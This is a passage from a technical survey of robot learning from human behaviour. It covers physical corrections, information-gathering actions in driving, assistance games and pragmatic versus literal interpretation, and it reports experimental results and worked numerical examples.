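The robot then replans with the new weights. If the mug's height feature is 0.8 on the planned path and 0.5 on the pushed one, and α = 2, the weight on height falls by 0.6. From then on the robot prefers low paths, so it will also carry the mug low over any second table further along.

The log-likelihood in the fourth step is linear in θ, so maximising it alone would produce ever larger weights. Only the prior prevents this, so α, which the engineer picks, determines how much one push counts. The method also treats successive pushes as independent evidence, although a person may need several pushes to make one correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by learning from the whole sequence.

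Two further simplifications make the method fast. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a belief, and it plans as if it were about to learn the true weights, so it never acts to gain information. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with a slower one that keeps a full belief, in a simulated task small enough to allow it. Both methods used the second simplification, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse a robot does by never seeking information. When the simulated person pushed as the model expected, normalised regret was 0.62 with the fast method and 0.55 with the full belief, a small difference compared with the much larger regret of a robot that didn't learn. In another simulation, a learning robot could keep a cup away from a laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent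 its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a real seven-jointed arm with ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. It tilted the cup in one, held the cup too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each participant corrected both a learning robot and an impedance-controlled one. With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one.

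Participants also rated the learning robot higher for understanding (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale) and collaboration (4.8 against 1.8), but not for predictability (4.7 against 4.9). One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". When a robot changes its objective in the middle of a movement, the person can work out its new objective only by watching what it does next.

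The test favoured the learning robot. The researchers chose the true objective and showed it to participants as a path to reproduce. They gave the robot the one feature that mattered in each task, so it had to learn only that feature's weight, and they compared it with a robot that could not learn. The study shows that a learning arm can save people physical work, but not that it can discover what they want when it has many features to choose from.

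### When a push changes too much

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm downwards without also twisting it. In the mug example, suppose the push that lowers the height feature by 0.3 also raises the tilt feature by 0.1, and the robot starts with a weight of −0.5 on tilt. The update moves this weight to −0.3, so the robot now places less weight on keeping the coffee from spilling. The person didn't intend this change and has to make another correction to undo it.

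Losey and colleagues tried a variant in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. (They scaled the features to equal sensitivity, since otherwise the choice of feature would depend on the units.) In the example, the robot lowers the weight on height and leaves the weight on tilt unchanged. In simulations with a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards herself, the variant reduced the time she spent correcting from 5.24 steps to 3.56. With a person who pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

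Twelve people then used both rules on the real arm, in one task where only the height was wrong and another where the height and the cup's angle were both wrong. When both were wrong, changing one weight at a time led to clearly better final weights. When only the height was wrong, changing one weight at a time made the robot better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the height, possibly because some pushes twisted the cup more than they lowered it and the robot discarded the part of the correction that the person had intended.

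In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo. But it made no significant difference to how hard or how long they pushed. It also didn't reduce the overall regret of the paths the arm followed, so the benefit to participants was mostly in the learning process.

### Probing for information

A robot that waits for informative behaviour may wait a long time. On an open motorway, attentive and distracted drivers look much alike, and a car learns the difference only when something happens that calls for a response. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, let the car cause such an event itself. It picks the plan that maximises

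R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(u_R; θ̂_H)) + λ(H(b) − E[H(b′)]).

The first term is the car's ordinary reward, given the response it expects from the driver. H(b) is the entropy of its current belief about the driver, and E[H(b′)] is the entropy it expects after seeing how she reacts. Their difference is the expected information gain, the same quantity used to choose questions for reward designers, and λ sets how much reward the car will give up for it. To keep the computation manageable, the car keeps a belief over only a few driving styles.

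Sadigh and colleagues' car probed how human drivers would respond, though nobody had programmed it to do so. It edged towards a driver's lane because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on, and it inched forward at a four-way stop for the same reason. In simulation and in a user study, they found that actively gathering information this way gave significantly better estimates of the driver's state than passive observation.

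Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. An attentive driver brakes in response to a nudge 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time, and the car assigns equal probability to each type. The nudge then provides 0.40 bits of information on average. If nudging lowers the car's reward by 0.3, the car nudges when λ is above about 0.76. Once the car assigns a 95% probability to the driver being attentive, the same nudge provides only 0.09 bits, so a car with λ = 1 does not nudge.

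In principle λ is unnecessary, because a planner that worked through everything it might later come to believe would value information by how much it improved later decisions. Dragan explains that this is intractable for continuous driving, so her group added the information bonus by hand. But the bonus rewards information whether or not the car will use it, so a car with a high λ has a reason to nudge a driver even when it is about to take the next exit and leave that driver behind.

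The danger is also greatest with distracted drivers, the people the car most needs to identify. The nudge is informative because they often don't react, and in the example 80% of them fail to brake. The car must therefore be able to get out of the way every time without relying on the driver to brake. Even if the cars don't collide, the nudge may startle the driver or make her brake in front of someone else. These effects influence the car's plan only if somebody has included them in R_R. The driver also never agreed to take part, unlike a reward designer answering questions.

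### Steering people to revealing choices

In a collaborative task, the robot can gather information less intrusively. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for "critical decision points", states where people with different goals would act differently next. The robot measures how much the predicted next actions differ for each pair of candidate goals and adds up the differences. The total is zero if every goal calls for the same action.

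In one task, a person and a robot took turns cooking one of 30 possible recipes, and only the person knew which. If the robot is unsure whether she is making salad or stew, which share many ingredients, it fetches the remaining shared ingredients and puts nothing in the pan or the bowl. She then reveals the dish when she adds the kale to one or the other. The robot's planner looks four moves ahead and prefers actions that are useful for many recipes. Since nobody can repeat an action, these actions run out, and the person soon has to do something specific to her recipe.

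The average recipe took 18.7 steps. The table shows how many unnecessary steps the simulated pair took with each method.

| Robot's method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering to revealing choices, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Steering to revealing choices, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Inferring the goal without steering | 11.0 |

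The information-gain robot fetched useless items, such as an onion for a smoothie, because the person's reaction would be informative. The delay from this probing came to more than a third of the task's length. A robot that did not steer at all did even worse, because it acted on poor early guesses. The third row suggests that revealing states alone are not enough. A robot that forgot what the pair had already done would take out both a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe uses together.

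All these people were simulated, and they followed the same recipe models the researchers had used to train the robot's goal predictor. They made no mistakes and had no option to wait. A real cook who wasn't ready to decide could wipe the counter instead, and the robot's steering would fail. In two demonstrations on a real robot, with a researcher as the cook, the method took one and three extra steps, while the alternatives took seven to ten.

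The second task was hide-and-seek, in which the robot was the seeker and tried to work out which route a hider was following. A hider who sees the seeker runs away, and the seeker can't infer the route from that reaction. So the seeker showed itself to drive the hider towards a junction where the hider's choice of path would indicate its route, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In physical trials with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took 27 time steps on average to make a catch, 24 fewer than when it simply chased the hider and 39 fewer than when it explored at random.

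### Goals that change halfway

Everything so far assumes that the person's goal stays the same throughout the task. If she changes her mind, the evidence from her earlier actions makes the robot slower to recognize her new goal. After eight actions that each triple the odds that she wants a salad rather than a smoothie, a robot that assumes a fixed goal needs eight equally strong actions towards a smoothie to get back to even odds.

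A simple remedy is for the robot to assume before each update that she may have switched goals. With two possible goals and a 5% chance of switching at every step, the robot's belief in the smoothie can't fall below 5% before it sees her next action, and her third action towards a smoothie makes the smoothie the more likely goal. But this filter discounts all old evidence equally. If she switches from a smoothie to a parfait, the chopped fruit is still useful, and it is still evidence of which parfait she has in mind.

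In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot decides which of a person's past actions still count. It keeps up to three candidate lists of her actions and adds each new action to all of them. As long as at least one list fits some recipe, the robot assumes her goal is unchanged. When none does, it infers that she has switched goals and goes back through her past actions, dropping the most specialised ones first, until the rest fit a single recipe together with her latest action. For each list, it plans a few moves ahead, again choosing broadly useful actions so that her next action will reveal more about her goal.

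The researchers simulated all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with interactions averaging 28.7 steps and including at most one switch. Some simulated people never switched goals, some switched but made no mistakes, and some switched and made mistakes in 10% of their steps. After a switch, the new method found the right goal sooner than a recursive Bayesian filter of the kind just described, and the pair wasted fewer steps. When the goal stayed fixed, both methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the midpoint, so the benefit seems to come from handling the switch.

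In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot recognised the change and fetched oatmeal for a parfait, while the filter didn't recognise it until the last step. Planning took 2 to 5 seconds per action, which is acceptable in a kitchen where people take turns but far too slow for traffic.

The rule for detecting a switch misses it if the cook changes to a recipe that also uses everything she has done so far, because nothing looks inconsistent. This may do no harm, since all her earlier work still counts toward the new recipe. The rule can also mistake a slip for a switch, because one wrong ingredient can look like a new plan. The method still beat the filter with people who made mistakes, but those mistakes were random, and real cooks may repeat the same ones.

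### Acting for the task

All of these methods assume that a person acts to get the task done. For example, she turns left because the fridge is on the left, and she pushes the robot's arm because she wants the mug lower. None of them accounts for the possibility that she chose an action to influence what the robot infers.

An opponent has a reason to mislead the seeker. The simulated hider returns to its route as soon as the seeker is out of sight, but a human player who suspected a trap could take a decoy turn at the junction where the seeker expects the hider to reveal its real route. The physical trials couldn't show this because the researcher driving the hider followed a prescribed strategy.

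A cooperative person may adapt their corrections to teach the robot. In Losey and colleagues' second study, participants knew which learning rule the arm was using. Some may have adapted by correcting the height first and the angle afterwards, in which case part of the one-at-a-time rule's advantage came from their teaching. Teachers also exaggerate their corrections. If a person wants the mug's height feature at 0.5 but pushes it down to 0.2 to make the correction clear, the weight falls by 1.2 instead of 0.6, and the robot may carry the mug lower than she wanted.

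## Assistance games: when the person knows the robot is learning

An exaggerated push misleads a robot that takes every correction literally. If the robot expected exaggeration, it could adjust for it, and a person who knew this could exaggerate safely. Assistance games model this kind of interaction, in which the person knows that the robot is learning from her and the robot knows that she knows this.

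*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with two flaws in the plan of letting a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should bring some to her. Second, the plan assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it, because she would have no reason to show where she keeps the spare coffee.

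### One reward that only one player knows

An assistance game consists of ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The states S, the two players' actions A^H and A^R and the transition probabilities T are as in a Markov decision process. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, R is the reward function, P₀ is a prior over starting states and parameters, and γ discounts later rewards. Play goes as follows:

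1. Chance draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ.
2. At each step, both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and the state changes according to T.

The human teaches and the robot learns because a better-informed robot obtains more reward for both of them, although the game does not reward teaching or learning directly.

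Each player's best policy depends on the other's, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the search for the best pair to a problem for a single planner. The reduction is possible because θ is the only private information in an assistance game. In cooperative games where every player may have private information, general algorithms take doubly exponential time. The single planner is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a list with one action for every possible θ, and she carries out the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for a planner that cannot see part of the state and keeps a belief about it instead. An optimal robot can therefore ignore the history of the interaction and use only the current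 state and its belief about θ.

This takes a lot of computation, because there are |A^H|^|Θ| lists to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to skip nearly all of them. A planner that works backwards from the end has already computed how the robot will respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate her best action for each θ directly. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this reduced the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works when the human is only noisily rational, whereas the original reduction requires her to make no mistakes.

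Large games remain intractable, so a common shortcut is to fix a model of how the person behaves, which makes her part of the robot's environment. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this for a conversational assistant. It gives the assistant a different user model from the one that drives the simulated user, because no assistant will have a perfect model of a real user. Most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose own environment has about 10^400 possible goals.

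### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In the smallest example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

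Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, which are worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behavior infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it plans for the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

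For any θ, starting with two staples brings a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips 92θ, and one of each 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that takes her teaching into account still responds to each action in the same way, so the two policies are in equilibrium. The example proves that when a robot expects expert demonstrations, a person's best response may be to give a different kind.

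A simulated experiment tested this on a grid where the reward depended on 3 or 10 features. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered while the robot inferred her reward with maximum-entropy IRL. In the second half, the robot started somewhere random and acted on its estimate. The expert took the most rewarding path. The teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

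Here φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the feature totals the robot would expect from someone whose reward is θ, and η is the weight she gives to teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching led to lower regret than expert demonstration and did better on two measures of how accurately the robot had inferred the reward (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three measures).

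Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it. One that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the teacher cannot distinguish them.

These teachers were programs, but people do something similar. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 online participants to cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. One group simply did the task. The other group knew that another person would watch their path and use what they learned from it on a different grid. This second group wandered across several safe colours and looped back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.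 A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the second group's paths, even though it assumed that no one was teaching.

Detours carried no penalty in this experiment, and both groups earned about the same reward. The result is good evidence that people teach when teaching doesn't lower their reward, but it doesn't show how much reward they would give up to teach.

### From a solitary expert to a pragmatic robot

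Once a person teaches, a robot that treats her as an expert may misread her. Researchers call her behaviour pedagogic. They call a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions as deliberate signals, much as a listener works out what a speaker means from what she chose to say. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up to this in four levels:

1. The solitary expert is noisily rational and acts as if there were no robot.
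2. The literal learner assumes that it is watching a solitary expert, runs ordinary IRL and acts on the result.
3. The teacher predicts how each of her actions would change the literal learner's belief and what it would do next. She values the action by what the two of them would then achieve.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching this teacher, and uses her choice probabilities in Bayes' rule.

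The levels could go on forever, since the teacher might next allow for the pragmatic robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead works backwards from the end of the game to find a fixed point, where the person's choices are noisily rational given how the robot interprets them, and the robot's interpretation is correct given how she chooses.

In one of their examples, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she is making a salad. She waits instead of chopping spinach. A literal robot fails to infer from this what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted a salad would have chopped the spinach, and it switches to soup. In larger simulated games with four recipes, the pairs prepared the right dish this often:

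| How reliably the person chooses | Expert and literal robot | Teacher and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Without error | 71% | 100% |

Signals help little when the person sends them unreliably. The two columns also differ in both the person and the robot, so the table doesn't show which one caused the improvement.

### When no action can redirect the robot

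Literal interpretation slows learning, and in a case given by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, it makes the robot build the wrong thing whatever the person does.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more, the person first. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

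Suppose the person wants the wide shape, to which the robot initially gives probability b. Her only sensible move is to place a block at the side. A solitary expert who wanted the tall shape would be indifferent between the side and the top, so she would place a block at the side half the time. When the literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

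If b is 0.25, the belief rises to 0.4. The robot places its block at the side only if the belief is above 0.5, so it puts the block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been sure that she wanted the tall shape and completed it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, the robot completes the tall shape after either first move. Raising β doesn't help, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the limit for a person who never makes mistakes.

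A similar limit applies in any game where an action is best for more than one goal. The literal robot has to divide its belief among those goals, so one such action can never make it certain of the person's goal. A real person could also shout or grab the robot's arm, but the model includes only block placements.

One round of best responses removes the limit. The teacher first works out her best response to a slightly noisy literal robot. With b = 0.25 and the robot's β set to 1, the robot places its block at the side with probability 0.40 after she places one there, and with probability 0.88 after she places one on top. Her two moves then have these expected values:

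| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| She wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and prefers the top, because it is less likely to confuse the robot. A block at the side now means "wide" and a block on top means "tall", so a pragmatic robot that expects a careful teacher becomes certain after one move. This holds for every b strictly between 0 and 1.

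The argument depends on the teacher imagining a robot that sometimes errs. If the literal robot never erred and b were below one third, it would complete the tall shape after either move, so she would have no reason to prefer one. The less noise she imagines, the smaller her preference becomes, and the more precisely she has to act on it. With the numbers in the table, she also has to be fairly reliable herself. A block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to about 0.86 if her own β is 5, but only to about 0.40 if it is 1, which is no better than the literal limit.

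Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough for what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one best teaching action, no two goals share one, and using it sacrifices no reward. The person and robot then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better, so their policies are an optimal equilibrium. An algorithm can check the conditions and compute the solution in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. In the office-supplies game, by contrast, the person sometimes gives up a little reward to teach.

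The only experiments were simulations of the two-shape puzzle. As the person's β grew, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's passed 0.5 and approached 1, even from a prior of 0.01 when β was high enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot corrigible if the person can redirect it in this way. Other researchers often use the word for a robot that accepts shutdown orders.

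### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can infer the wrong goal if the person isn't sending signals. Someone who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to the robot will start at the side half the time. When she does, the pragmatic robot will be certain that she wants the wide one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Their result covers every game in which both players receive the same payoff, and it ranks the four possible pairs:

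teacher and pragmatic robot ≥ teacher and literal robot ≥ expert and literal robot ≥ expert and pragmatic robot.

The proof takes one step per inequality. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the teacher, so no other robot does better with her. The teacher, also by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as the expert, who ignores the robot's learning. The literal robot is the best response to the expert, so no other robot does better with the expert. The argument assumes only that people's teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot, not that they teach perfectly.

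The average scores in the block puzzle follow this order. The table applies when b = 0.25, the prior is accurate and nobody makes mistakes.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Person who acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The literal robot gets 1.5 with anyone, because it always builds the tall shape, which is right three times out of four. The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach. So the theorem implies that a designer who knows nothing about the users risks less with a literal robot, but that the choice otherwise depends on how many users teach and on what is at stake.

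Malik and colleagues paired several kinds of simulated people and robots in a cooking game with four recipes. Their simulations suggest that the person's behaviour may matter much more than how the robot interprets it. Both robots in this table assume the person makes no mistakes. The figures are the share of games that ended with the right dish.

| Person's actual behaviour | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
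|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 97% | 96% |
| Acts as if alone, no mistakes | 70% | 74% |
| Acts as if alone, some mistakes | 38% | 36% |

The difference between 70% and 74% is probably chance, because in theory no robot can beat the literal one in that row. A literal robot that expected mistakes did worse with teachers, at about 75%, perhaps because it treated some of their signals as mistakes.

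To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan reused the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. A literal and a pragmatic robot each guessed which of the eight reward functions a participant had. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But with the people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pragmatic robot had done better.

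Milli and Dragan suspected that people who set out to teach do so only some of the time. The model of a solitary expert was the better fit for 89.7% of the participants who were just doing the task, but the model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. In a simulated population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in unidentified ways, and the literal robot was more robust to those differences too.

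A blend of the expert and teacher models predicted participants' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot using the blend inferred their rewards no better. Milli and Dragan show with a nine-observation example that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring objectives. The better predictor gives the observed actions four times the probability, but gives the true objectives a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. The example depends on a faulty prior, though. The robot assumes that two objectives are equally common when one is twice as common in the data, and the worse predictor's error happens to offset that mistake.

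Other human evidence is more favourable to pragmatic robots. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people, most with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told them that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that did not. The student was clearly more successful than the observer with five possible recipes, but about equal with two, three or four, and its overall advantage was not significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 preferred the student. Many said they behaved much the same way with both, which suggests that people may teach even when the robot doesn't expect it. But the participants had also been told what each robot was for, and people using a robot at home may not be.

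In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), people gave live feedback in words, and a learner with built-in assumptions about what people imply did better than a literal learner (p = 0.019). Those assumptions were simpler than a full model of a teacher who anticipates the learner. Words are also made for communication, whereas a block at the side may not be meant to communicate anything.

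In a 2026 response to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic strategies make a robot more responsive to people's actions, whether or not its model of people is accurate, and so give people more control over the outcome. In the block puzzle, a person who learns the code can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but when b is below one third, nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot. This is a good argument for judging robots by both their average reward and what people can make them do.

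The theorem still holds, though, and the extra control is useful only to someone who knows the code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also expect pragmatic reasoning to reduce the overconfidence of literal robots, but it can increase overconfidence when the person isn't teaching. In the puzzle, the pragmatic robot becomes certain after a move that should have raised its belief only to 0.4.

### Agreeing on a code

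The solution to an assistance game is also an equilibrium. It requires the shared prior and common knowledge of how the robot updates its beliefs from the person's actions, whereas equilibrium planners assume common knowledge of the reward.

This requirement is fairly modest in the block puzzle because the code is the same for every prior. In general, though, the best signal depends on what the robot currently believes, so the teacher must track that belief. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can calculate it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as noise in her choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing both policies together amounts to programming the human as well as the robot, which is impossible in practice, but they suggest the solution might still help train people as teachers.

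There may also be more than one code. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object is an equilibrium, but so is pressing it for the red object, as long as the robot interprets it that way. They expect people to settle on the obvious pairing, much as Schelling's separated couple might both think of the same floor. For Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the obvious starting point is the solitary expert. Both players can work out what she would do and build the code from there, but only if they have the same expert in mind.

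If a person and a robot meet often enough, they may be able to learn a code instead. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the person has a possibly new preference and acts on it. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, responds, and then observes the reward they both receive. Neither player needs a prior. The measure of success is assistance regret:

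α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

The assistant's policy pairs each human action with one response, and for each preference the person picks the pair that serves her best. Adding a pair never hurts, but it helps less the more pairs there already are. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms to guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to this value. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

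In their algorithms, the person changes her code rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn it, and the assistant adapts quickly, running a separate learning process for each of her actions. Regret then grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a way for the person to communicate a new phrasebook through a sequence of actions, regret grows only with √T, and halving the average shortfall takes 4 times as many rounds.

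These guarantees replace the shared prior with other assumptions. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which for a household robot probably means someone has to rate its work. The person's sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance, so the robot's actions can't change what the person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this condition. Each player also takes only one action per round, whereas cooking a meal together takes many.

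The guarantee's most demanding assumption is that the person also follows an algorithm, in which she calculates from her past preferences what both players should do and then does her part. The guarantee applies to a real user only to the extent that she behaves like this algorithm.

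## Modelling what the person believes about the robot

Assistance games assume that the person knows how the robot learns from her. A stranger in traffic knows much less, and some of her beliefs about the robot may be wrong. Those mistaken beliefs distort what the robot infers about her objectives, because her actions depend on what she expects the robot to do.

In the earlier braking example, seeing the driver brake once raised the robot car's belief that she was "yielding" rather than "aggressive" from 0.5 to 0.73. That figure is right only if she knows what the car is about to do. Suppose she wrongly thinks that it will not yield. Going would then seem to risk a crash, so even the aggressive type would brake with probability 0.7, and the yielding type with probability 0.9. After she brakes, the belief in "yielding" should be only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 0.56. The error grows if she brakes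 repeatedly. After three times, a car that ignores her beliefs is 95% sure that she is yielding, when it should be only 68% sure.

A car that is uncertain about what she expects can try to infer that as well. If it initially assigns equal probability to her expecting what it really plans and to her thinking it won't yield, seeing her brake once raises its belief in "yielding" to 0.63 and the probability that she has the wrong idea about the car to 0.62. The car can try to correct that wrong idea, for instance by slowing down early enough for her to notice.

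### When beliefs and strategies depend on each other

The robot's behaviour changes what people expect of it, and a shrewd observer will ask whether the robot is behaving that way to influence her. Game theory's full solution to this problem is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) defines as a strategy for each player together with a system of beliefs. Each strategy must be a best response given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule.

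An example from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* shows how the two depend on each other. A person and a robot set a table over two rounds. In each round, either can carry up to two plates, but they can't both carry at once. Each earns 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, and a player who carries u plates in a round loses θu², where θ measures that player's dislike of effort. The robot's θ_R is 0.2. The person knows only that it lies between 0 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. If her estimate of θ_R rises above one third, she will carry two plates herself in the second round.

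The robot brings one plate in the first round, and she has to work out what that means.

1. Suppose the robot isn't trying to influence her. A second plate would earn it 1 point and cost it 3θ_R, so it stops at one only if θ_R is above one third. If θ_R were above 1, it wouldn't carry any. She therefore puts θ_R between 1/3 and 1, or 2/3 on average, and carries the next two plates.
2. A robot that foresees this has a reason to stop at one plate even if a second would be easy. It then gets 3 − θ_R, compared with 4 − 8θ_R if it carries all four plates itself. Stopping is better whenever θ_R is above one seventh.
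3. A person who sees through the trick concludes only that θ_R is between 1/7 and 1, or 4/7 on average. This is still above one third, so she still carries two plates, and the robot still does best by bringing one. Strategies and beliefs now fit together.

The reasoning converges quickly because the game has two rounds and one unknown number. In general, the players need an action and a belief for every possible history of play. *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015) points out that the number of histories grows exponentially over time. Two cars with three actions each can produce about 3.5 billion histories in ten steps.

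Game theorists can split the problem into stages and work through them one by one, but each stage still contains the circular reasoning of the plate example. According to *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), such methods had by then solved only games with two players and two steps.

### Letting the other driver be wrong

Chen and colleagues avoid the full problem by separating estimation from planning. Each car estimates the other's objective and then plans as if both objectives were common knowledge. A car that plans this way doesn't try to influence the other driver's beliefs, but its designers must still choose how it estimates the other driver's objective.

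Both cars hold a shared belief b(θ_R, θ_H), a probability for each combination of objectives, which they update with the noisy-rationality formula after every move. (The belief also covers how noisily each driver chooses.) The two ways of reading off an estimate are

- non-empathetic: argmax over θ_H of b(θ_H | true θ_R);
- empathetic: argmax over θ_R and θ_H together of b(θ_R, θ_H).

A non-empathetic robot reasons as if the other driver knew its true objective. An empathetic robot looks for the pair of objectives that best explains how both cars have behaved. If its estimate of θ_R differs from its true objective, it has learned that the other driver is probably mistaken about that objective. It still plans using the true one.

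Chen and colleagues tested both methods on two simulated cars approaching an intersection without signals at 18 metres per second. The cars could only speed up or slow down. Each was either aggressive, meaning that it put less weight on avoiding close passes, or non-aggressive. The shared belief initially gave each car an 80% probability of being one type, such as non-aggressive. That type was correct for both cars in some scenarios and wrong for both in others.

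When the shared belief was wrong, two empathetic cars earned a higher total reward than two non-empathetic ones and collided less. The non-empathetic cars never chose the policy that matched both cars' true types. An empathetic car tended to find that policy when it was behind the other car. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the leading car's acceleration reveals more about its driver. When the shared belief was right, empathy made little difference and did no harm.

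The size of the benefit is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues show plots of the trajectories but no collision rates, and they hypothesized only that empathy would help from some starting positions. Empathy also requires more computation. With four possible types per driver, an empathetic car has to consider 16 combinations instead of 4 for two cars, and 64 instead of 16 for three.

### Two drivers learning at once

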